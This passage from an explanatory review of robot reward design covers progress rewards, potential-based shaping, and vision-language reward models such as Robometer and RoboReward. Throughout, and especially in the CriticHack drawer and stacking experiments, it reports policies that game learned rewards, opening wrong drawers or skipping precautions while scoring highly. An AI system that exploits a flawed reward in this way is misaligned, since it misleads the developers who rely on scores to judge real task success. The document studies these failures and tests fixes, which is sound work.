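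The most direct test of the objective is to change only the reward and keep the model, the data and the training algorithm the same. In the dropped-plate example from *OopsieVerse*, a penalty for damage made most attempts safe. *CriticHack* similarly used true task completion as a control for a learned reward. If the behaviour doesn't change, the reward may still have been wrong, because the robot may never have tried the safe sequence and so had no chance to learn that it is rewarded.

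Behaviour cloning has no reward to change, but developers could change the weights in its loss. In the Jar tasks, they could weight the moments around closing the jar ten times as heavily as the rest and train on the same 40 demonstrations per task. If the robot then more often closed the jar before lifting it, without becoming less accurate elsewhere, equal weighting was part of the problem. If it still lifted open jars but could close one on request, developers could next check whether it can tell from its cameras that the jar is open.

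## Does rewarding progress keep the steps safe and in order?

Designers can also give a robot a progress reward, which it earns during the task for appearing to get closer to the goal. The main purpose is to make long tasks learnable, because a single reward at the end gives the robot very little to learn from.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when a robot is rewarded only for finishing a task, every rollout earns the same return until the first success, so nothing guides its exploration. Suppose a task has four subtasks, and an untrained robot has a 10% chance of completing each one it reaches. About one rollout in 10,000 would earn a reward given only at the end, while about one in ten would earn something if each subtask were rewarded.

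### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the rest. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

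Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this kind of reward in a controlled experiment (*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, 2026). Their simulated agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a wall or in a line of lava. When they added a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the agent did not learn the task in any of 20 training runs. By their calculation, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares yielded a return of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

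### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how good the state is. The robot then receives an extra reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change those policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

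Suppose a robot slides a can between a far position with a potential of 0.2 and a near position with a potential of 0.6, and γ is 0.99.

| Move | Reward for approach only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 0.4 | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394 |
| Near to far | 0 | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.402 |
| Whole loop, with discounting | 0.4 | 0.394 − 0.99 × 0.402 ≈ −0.004 |

With the approach-only reward, repeating the loop forever earns a total discounted reward of 0.4 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 20, far more than the reward of 1 for putting the can on a plate. With the potential-based reward, each loop slightly reduces the total.

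The same cancellation happens over a whole rollout. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the two ends remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s at the end) − Φ(s at the start)

Here T is the number of steps. If designers set the potential of every final state to zero, the total is minus the starting potential, whatever the robot did in between. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

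Müller and Kudenko tested this guarantee with very poor potentials. They trained a potential on comparisons between pairs of images, and in one simulated door-opening experiment they made every comparison wrong. The robot still learned to open the door.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward leads to the same updates as starting with Φ as an initial estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore gives the robot better initial estimates, and further experience can correct a bad one.

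According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee and can change the optimal policy.

### A guarantee that also preserves omissions

If the original reward omits a prerequisite, potential-based shaping can't add it. In the earlier coffee-can example, letting the bottle fall was worth 0.82 and moving it first was worth 0.57. Suppose the designers give a potential of 0.5 to every unfinished state in which the bottle stands safely on the table, and zero to all other states. The robot receives about 0.5 when it sets the bottle down. Each later step subtracts 0.005, and the last step subtracts 0.5. After discounting, these shaping rewards add up to exactly zero, so letting the bottle fall is still worth 0.25 more than moving it first.

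An ordinary one-off bonus of 0.5 for setting the bottle down would reverse the ranking. The robot reaches that point in 81% of attempts, after about 15 steps, so the bonus would add about 0.35 to the value of the safe route, raising it to 0.92. This works because the bonus changes the objective, so the designers have to know that the bottle matters. They also have to prevent the robot from collecting the bonus repeatedly.

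*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, includes a task in which order does matter. An agent has to collect four numbered flags in sequence and then go to a goal. The potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected, but the original task itself requires the sequence. The designers also added a record of the collected flags to the state. In a robot task, an automaton could keep such a record.

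### More accidents during training

The theorem says which policies are best, but not what happens while a robot is learning. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest safe path. These are the results with the larger of two fields of view:

| Added reward | Early training episodes that ended in lava | Final success |
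|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 61% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 93% |

Each row is an average over ten runs. The shortest-path potential led the agent through the gap and sped up learning, but the straight-line potential had no clear effect on learning speed.

The rule that every final state has a potential of zero could explain the extra accidents. In this experiment, the potential rose from −1 at the start to zero at the goal. Lava also ended the episode, so its potential was zero too. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. These differences cancel over a whole episode, but an untrained agent learns partly from the rewards for individual steps. If breaking a glass ends a robot's rollout, a badly chosen potential could encourage breakages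 early in training in the same way.

### Learning progress from labelled stages

Distance is hard to define for tasks such as folding a crumpled T-shirt. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to estimate progress from video. People marked where each stage began and ended in the demonstrations. The simpler of two labelling schemes had five stages, shown here with their average share of the time: taking the shirt from a pile (5%), moving it to the centre of the table (5%), flattening it (25%), folding it (55%) and putting it in a corner (10%). The researchers discarded demonstrations that lacked a stage or contained a serious mistake, such as hitting the table hard.

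They then gave every video frame a progress value:

progress = P + ατ

Here P is the combined share of the earlier stages, α is the share of the current stage, and τ is the fraction of the current stage that has passed. Halfway through flattening, progress is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225. A flat shirt always gets a progress label of 0.35, however long the flattening took. When labels depend only on elapsed time, a flat shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

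The model receives the first image of the rollout, eight recent images taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. One network predicts the stage, and another predicts the progress within it. During training, the researchers added some earlier frames in reverse order so the model would learn to recognise lost progress.

Chen and colleagues used these predictions to reweight the training examples in behaviour cloning. For each one, they calculated how much progress the demonstrator made over 25 actions, which take less than a second. Examples with a gain of more than 0.01 got full weight, those with a smaller gain got partial weight, and those where progress fell got zero. They fine-tuned the VLA model π0 on 200 hours of demonstrations and tested it on a real robot.

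| Training method | Folds from a flat start | Folds from a crumpled start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ordinary cloning, only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Cloning weighted by ReWiND, an earlier progress model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor model that replaces the stages of each task with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, so people no longer have to label stages for every new task. A robot practised folding shorts using the model's progress predictions as rewards, and its successes from a crumpled start rose from 4 to 8 of 12 trials. When the same starting policy practised with a reward only for final success, it succeeded in 2 of 12. The samples are small, but the results support the idea that progress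 rewards help robots learn long tasks.

### What SARM does with a skipped stage

SARM has no explicit rule about the order of stages. It predicts the current stage from images, so skipping a stage lowers the score only if the omission is visible. In one failed rollout, the robot nearly finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner unfolded. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, but SARM did not. SARM also correctly sorted 35 of 36 rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures.

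Skipping a stage can look like very fast progress if the omission isn't visible. If a demonstrator skips flattening and the model misclassifies the next movements as folding, predicted progress jumps from 0.10 to at least 0.35, and the weighting rule gives those movements full weight. The researchers removed demonstrations with missing stages when they trained the progress model, but they did not label the 200 hours of demonstrations used to train the policy.

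The weighting rule can also reduce the weight of a precaution that isn't on the list of stages. Suppose a demonstrator moves a cup out of the way before flattening the shirt. If predicted progress stays level, the movement gets at most half weight. If it falls, the movement gets no weight, and the policy doesn't learn it. The rule also favours speed. To get full weight, progress must be fast enough to finish the whole task in about a minute and a half, which only about the fastest 5% of demonstrations do.

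The score also doesn't account for harm, so a movement that knocks over the cup but advances the fold can get full weight. These possibilities follow from the formulas, but the experiments don't show how often they occur, because the researchers tested only whether the robot folded the shirt neatly within a time limit.

### Three steps out of four

Many benchmarks also use progress to evaluate finished policies:

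progress score = completed subtasks / all subtasks

This gives more detail than a pass or fail. In *SARM2*, for example, a robot had to pick up an eraser, steady a whiteboard with its other hand, wipe off all the letters and stop. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. The best policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and averaged 97.5%, so both failed attempts must have scored 75%, which means the robot cleaned the whole board but did not stop correctly. The scale gives no separate credit for steadying the board, although the task requires it.

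A progress score can also be high when the robot has made the task impossible. In the earlier example, the robot must open a fridge, pick up a bottle, place it inside and close the fridge. One robot could pull the door hard enough to bend the hinge, then pick up the bottle and put it inside. It would score 0.75 for completing three of the four subtasks, even though the door could no longer close. Another robot that opened the door gently and picked up the bottle before running out of time would score only 0.5, although it could still finish with more time.

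Averages can be misleading in the same way. Suppose pulling gently opens the door 60% of the time, and pulling hard opens it 95% of the time but always bends the hinge. If the door stays shut, the robot stops and scores zero. If it opens, the robot completes every remaining subtask that is still possible.

| Method | Average progress score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Pull gently | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 60% |
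| Pull hard | 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71 | 0% |

A developer who chose the policy with the higher progress score would choose one that never finishes the task. If the developer also used the score as a reward, training would favour pulling hard.

The count of completed subtasks also doesn't depend on their order. A robot gets the same count whether it closes a jar before carrying it to a shelf or carries the jar open, spills some of its contents and closes it afterwards. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks designed to measure capability are not enough to assess procedural safety.

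### When a distance stops measuring progress

Some robots use a learned measure of progress to plan their actions. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that moves an agent between two simulated rooms joined by a door. A neural network converts each camera image into 192 numbers. The planner predicts the results of many action sequences and chooses the one whose final image is closest to the goal image, measured by the distance between their sets of numbers.

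The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Singh found the learned distance informative only at short range.

| True distance to the goal | Average learned distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The learned distance hardly changes beyond about 80 units from the goal, and it starts to fall beyond about 120. An agent far from the goal can therefore improve its score by moving farther away. In 26 of the 37 failures on the longer task, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

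Singh then kept the trained network and changed only the planner's objective, replacing it with a prediction of how many steps apart two images were. Success on the longer task rose from 26% to 98%. For pairs of points the same straight-line distance apart, the prediction was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, so it partly reflected how easily the agent could reach a place, as well as how near it was.

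A closed fridge door is like that wall. A bottle just outside the door is close to its shelf, but the robot has to open the door first. A better estimate of the remaining steps might help with prerequisites that physically block the goal. It would not help with the bottle on the coffee can, because letting the bottle fall takes fewer steps.

The experiment involved navigation, not manipulation, in one simple environment. The new objective was also less reliable with another version of the network, where the agent reached 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% using a simpler objective based on its estimated position.

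### Rewards written by people and language models

Engineers often write dense rewards, which give feedback at nearly every step, by hand. In a simulated kitchen, Müller and Kudenko used as the reward the negative sum of two distances, from the gripper to an object's handle and from the object to its target position. This reward does not depend on how hard the robot pulls or what happens to other objects. In a separate button-pressing task, the benchmark's hand-written dense reward led to worse final policies than a reward for success combined with potential-based shaping.

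An omission of this kind caused the dropped plates in the experiment by Balaji and colleagues. A penalty for damage largely solved the problem, but the researchers first had to identify avoiding damage as a requirement.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts writing rewards. The experts typically judged how good each state and action was by itself, although a learning algorithm maximises the total over a rollout. As a result, some of their rewards specified the wrong task. Booth and colleagues also found that experts can tune a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it works poorly with others. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) developed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward before training, with examples from autonomous driving.

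Language models can now write these rewards as code. Eureka, a system from 2023, prompts a language model for several reward functions, trains a policy with each one in simulation, and uses the results to prompt for better versions. It compares the versions by a task score that people supply. If that score counts only whether the can reaches the plate, a reward function that also protects the bottle scores no higher for doing so.

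Code of this kind also needs exact information about the scene, and *SARM* (Chen et al.) notes that such information is rarely available outside simulation. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, adds a request for safe behaviour to the language model's instructions. This can produce reward terms that the task score would not have encouraged, but someone has to include that request, and the language model has to identify which hazards matter in the scene.

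## Can reward models that watch video supply a better objective?

A visual reward model learns to score a rollout from camera images and the instruction. It doesn't need a simulator's record of every object's position, so engineers can use it on a real robot. One model can also score many tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROBOREWARD* that without such a model, people have to label each attempt by hand or tune a hand-written reward by trial and error.

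### How Robometer scores a video

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a model that takes the instruction and eight frames from a video of the rollout. For each frame, Robometer outputs an estimate of progress from 0 to 1 and a probability that the task is complete. It is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, and was trained on more than a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot.

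They trained it to make three predictions:

- Progress: in a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- Success: the target is 1 once the task is finished and 0 before that.
- Preference: given two videos and one instruction, the model predicts which video shows the task done better.

Unlike SARM's stage-based labels, the progress target depends only on elapsed time. Failed rollouts have no progress target because nobody knows how much progress they contain. The preference objective can still use them, since it only requires ranking a failed attempt below a successful one. The researchers also paired videos of different tasks and, like SARM's developers, played parts of some videos backwards to show lost progress.

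Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a robot to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. Success rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. Robometer's success estimate also determined when each attempt ended, so a person only had to reset the scene. In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

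### A score from one to five

RoboReward gives one score from 1 to 5 at the end of a rollout. A 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Because every level describes the final state, even a model that applied the scale perfectly could give a 5 to a robot that carried a jar open and closed it afterwards.

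Most public robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures from them. They paired videos with new instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. They added real policy rollouts that people had scored, for a total of about 45,000 training examples.

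On 2,831 human-checked test examples, the larger version, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
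| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, they also found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Developers can therefore reasonably pick the reward model that best separates good rollouts from bad ones, then confirm that the policy succeeds more often as training proceeds.

### A dropped marker and a cup of coffee

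Liang and colleagues show a rollout in which a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress estimate falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. During training, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and this score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

These examples come from the developers of a competing model. The marker comparison also applies RoboReward to every frame, although Lee and colleagues trained it to score the end of a rollout. This mismatch matters less for the wrong-object error, which concerns whether the task is complete.

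Robometer's scores depend on how detailed the instruction is. Liang and colleagues tested it on a video of a robot making coffee, a task that includes picking up the pod, closing the lid and placing the cup. The progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily through the stages when it was detailed.

This suggests that developers could specify intermediate steps in words. But the researchers give only one illustration, without numbers, and in it the robot performs the steps. To show that a detailed instruction keeps the estimate low when the robot skips a required step, they would also have to score a rollout in which it leaves the lid open.

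Liang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a few frames limits the model's memory of key events in very long tasks. In a 300-step rollout, eight evenly spaced frames are about 43 steps apart, so a short violation can fall between two of them. The model also does not directly measure contact force or grip firmness, and its training did not cover safety-critical states.

### The reward rises and the task is never solved

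Developers can also use a general vision-language model to judge success without training it on robot videos. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tried this on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which an arm has to pick up a nut and put it in place. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the video showed success and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

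The model often labeled the task a success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. A policy can collect that reward without learning the rest of the task. True success stays at zero, so a developer who measured it would notice at once.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by rewriting the instruction before training. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept a wording if it improved the verdicts on a few demonstrations:

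score of a wording = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight penalises a false success far more than a missed one. In another task, putting a can in its place, the best wording cut false successes on the demonstrations from 26.1% to zero, but the model then recognised only 68.8% of true successes, down from 100%. The new wordings produced better policies in most tasks. When a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, it succeeded as often as one trained with a manually defined test of success.

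The researchers made the unfinished clips by cutting the demonstrations short, so the clips show correct work that has not ended yet. None shows a robot reaching the right final state carelessly. A wording can therefore score perfectly on these clips and still count a run as successful even though the robot skipped a precaution.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice because true success rises along with it. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres, and the drawer above it starts partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further, the rollout counts as a wrong-object failure.

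The researchers began with a policy trained only on demonstrations. They trained five copies of it using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward and, as a control, five more using the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The training algorithm and amount of practice were the same, so only the reward differed. They then tested every policy on the same 512 scenes, and later ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm without further training.

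| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer as the objective, success in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures also rose, by 10.9 points. With true completion as the objective, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-object failures changed by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The increase in wrong-object failures appeared in all five Robometer runs and in three more that the researchers ran on a second machine.

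Each real-robot figure comes from 120 trials. For each of the two trained conditions, the researchers ran three policies 40 times each. The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. We can't tell from these trials whether the two rewards lead to different success rates, since that gap was only 2.5 points and its interval easily includes zero.

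The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures. For a second starting policy, the researchers compared each scene's outcome before and after training with Robometer. Ordinary failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

Liang and colleagues trained with Robometer in a different way, rewarding progress and ending the attempt once the success probability exceeded 0.6. That method also increased wrong-object failures by 11.1 points in the drawer task. On a large set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with only 73% of true successes.

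Training with Robometer does not always have this effect. Liang and colleagues report that their robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object in the bowl task. Luo and colleagues also ran 20 smaller experiments with Robometer and another visual reward, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them.

### Why overall accuracy hides the fault

Robometer looks accurate on the starting policy's rollouts. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, is 0.850. A perfect model would reach 1, and random scores would give 0.5.

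But the failures include two very different groups. Of the 424 failures, 352 were ordinary ones in which the robot made little progress, and 72 were wrong-object failures. Robometer separates successes from ordinary failures with an AUROC of 0.914, and from wrong-object failures with one of only 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

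(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850

Ordinary failures make up 83% of the total, so they largely determine the average. A reward model can therefore score well on such a test while being nearly useless at identifying the one type of failure that training will make more common.

To see whether Robometer distinguishes the drawers, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell close to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher than videos of it opening the top one (0.75 versus 0.60). Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

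Liang and colleagues had reported that, given two videos of different tasks, Robometer picks the one that matches the instruction 98% of the time. The results are compatible if most of those pairs differ in more than which of two similar objects the robot handles. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

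### Which behaviours training increases

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard description of reinforcement learning that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r is the reward for a whole rollout, and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of rollouts differs from π₀'s. β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference, so a large β means weak optimisation.

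Suppose training makes one rollout τ slightly more likely. The reward term gains r(τ) for each unit of added probability, and the cost term takes away β × (log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1). At the best policy, the difference must be the same for every rollout, because otherwise training could gain by shifting probability from one rollout to another. Solving for π gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is about 1 + r/β. The share of an outcome, such as wrong-object failures, then changes by a factor of about

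1 + (average reward of that outcome − average reward of all rollouts)/β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. This rule predicts which behaviours training will make more common, whereas a score is hackable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order.

In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all rollouts 0.32, which implies that ordinary failures averaged about 0.18. The table shows the effect of moderate optimisation (1/β = 2), assuming every rollout of a given kind has the same score.

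| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier, exp(2 × score) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Ordinary failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score highly, so both become more common at the expense of ordinary failures. At 1/β = 10, ordinary failures have almost disappeared, leaving about 61% successes and 37% wrong-object failures. As 1/β increases further, successes slowly replace wrong-object failures because they score slightly higher.

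Real scores vary within each outcome, which can reverse that last step. The policy generates its movements from random numbers. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sets of these numbers. The highest-scoring choices led to the wrong drawer. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 rollouts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would notice this problem because the success rate falls.

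Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the individual scores of the 512 starting rollouts, choosing β to match the increase in reward from training. The formula predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured changes were 10.0 and 10.2. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation because it can only shift probability among things the starting policy already does, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

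### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so developers can apply it before training. They run the policy, label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the rollouts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score above the rollouts they compete with, developers can expect those failures to increase. This check took 120 to 512 rollouts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

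In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so its score should be compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaces stacking the target, and the scores for those two outcomes should be compared. Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. With a decoy of nearly the same red, the researchers predicted more wrong stacks only when the decoy stood in that position.

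| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score it competes with | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, progress reward from Robometer | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
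| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in the other position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys together | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. The small rise in the fifth row was no larger than the rise under true completion. The researchers made seven predictions before training and two afterwards, for the two drawer policies trained on Robometer's success score. The stacking results are the most persuasive, because swapping the two cubes alone turned a large increase into a complete disappearance. However, all nine cases come from two short tasks and one kind of failure.

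The check also flagged the problem on real video. On the physical robot, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of the policy's trials. People would have to label such videos by hand, which is practical for a hundred rollouts but not for thousands. They would also have to know which failure to look for, because the check compares only outcomes that somebody has defined.

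### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by hiding changes to the wrong objects, which had earned failed rollouts high scores. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again, and had Robometer score the new images. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position, so the robot seemed to have achieved little.

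Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. When the researchers rendered the images again without resetting the objects, the problem remained, so the improvement came from the reset.

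The researchers also tried a simpler repair that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, but it failed. In the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer that far, so almost every success lost its reward. After training, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 scenes.

In another repair, the researchers trained a small classifier on 384 labelled rollouts to recognise success in the drawer task, then used its output as the reward. With the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier works only for the task its labels describe, so this repair loses the main advantage of a general reward model.

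### What the rule implies for skipped prerequisites

*CriticHack* tested robots acting on the wrong object and did not test the order of steps, so applying its rule to skipped prerequisites is an inference. A robot that skips a precaution and reaches the goal probably looks even more successful than one that opens the wrong drawer. If a visual reward model gives skipping the precaution a similar score, training should make it more common.

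The *SafeStage* results illustrate the size of the effect. With the plain instruction, 9.8% of those rollouts were safe successes, 23.9% were unsafe successes and 66.3% failed. Suppose a reward model gave every success 0.64 and every failure 0.18, as Robometer roughly did with the drawers. With 1/β = 2, safe successes would rise to about 16% of all attempts and unsafe successes to about 40%. The share of successes that were unsafe would stay at 71%.

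A small deduction for visible damage would not at first stop unsafe successes from becoming more common. To become less common from the start, they would have to score below the average of all rollouts, which is about 0.24 in this example. A score of 0.5 would still make them more common until the average rose above 0.5. In the drawer experiment, training with Robometer raised the average score only from 0.32 to about 0.46.

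Success rates would not reveal the problem either, because an unsafe success still counts as a success. Wrong-object failures do lower the success rate, which is why the policies trained on Robometer succeeded somewhat less often than those trained on true completion. The closest *CriticHack* comes to measuring unsafe success is the share of rollouts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled out the upper one. That share rose by 5.1 points with Robometer and by 3.7 points with true completion, a difference within the margin of error. Training on an exact measure of the goal can therefore increase a side effect that the measure leaves out.

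The re-rendering repair could make the reward less accurate for some prerequisites. The instruction in the coffee-can task does not name the bottle, so the repair would reset the bottle's position in the images, and the reward model would have no evidence that it fell to the floor. The repair helps when the robot would otherwise get undeserved credit for moving an unnamed object, but when moving the object should lower the reward, the images have to show its real position.

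The check itself should carry over more easily. Developers could label the starting policy's rollouts as safe successes, unsafe successes and failures, then see whether the unsafe successes score above the average. To check a rule about the order of steps, they would need to label the whole video, not just the final frame. Liang and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety output to Robometer and training it on safety labels, but someone would first have to define the violations.

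## Can prerequisites be written into the objective or imposed as constraints?

Suppose a robot is holding a closed jar above a table. It may have closed the jar before lifting it, or lifted the jar open and closed it in the air. The arm, jar and lid are in the same positions either way, so a reward that depends only on the current state is the same in both cases.

A reward could penalize the second rollout earlier by subtracting points whenever the jar is open and off the table. This works if the robot can see the lid at every step, but this kind of penalty fails when no single observation shows the mistake. For example, if a robot has to rinse a cup before filling it, the cup may look the same whether or not the robot rinsed it.

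Judging success from camera images adds a separate difficulty. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a robot has to store an object in a drawer, closing the empty drawer produces an image that resembles success. The image doesn't show that the drawer is empty, though a simulator's records would.

### What a Markov reward can't express

A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of rollouts. They proved that under each definition there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

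In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others. In another, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

A kitchen version of the second example shows why this is impossible. A robot wipes two chopping boards, one after the other, and must use a different cloth on each. Its state records only which board is in front of it. Let r₁ be the reward for the first wipe and r₂ the reward for the second, with cloths A and B. Then:

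[r₁(A) + r₂(B)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(A)] = [r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)]

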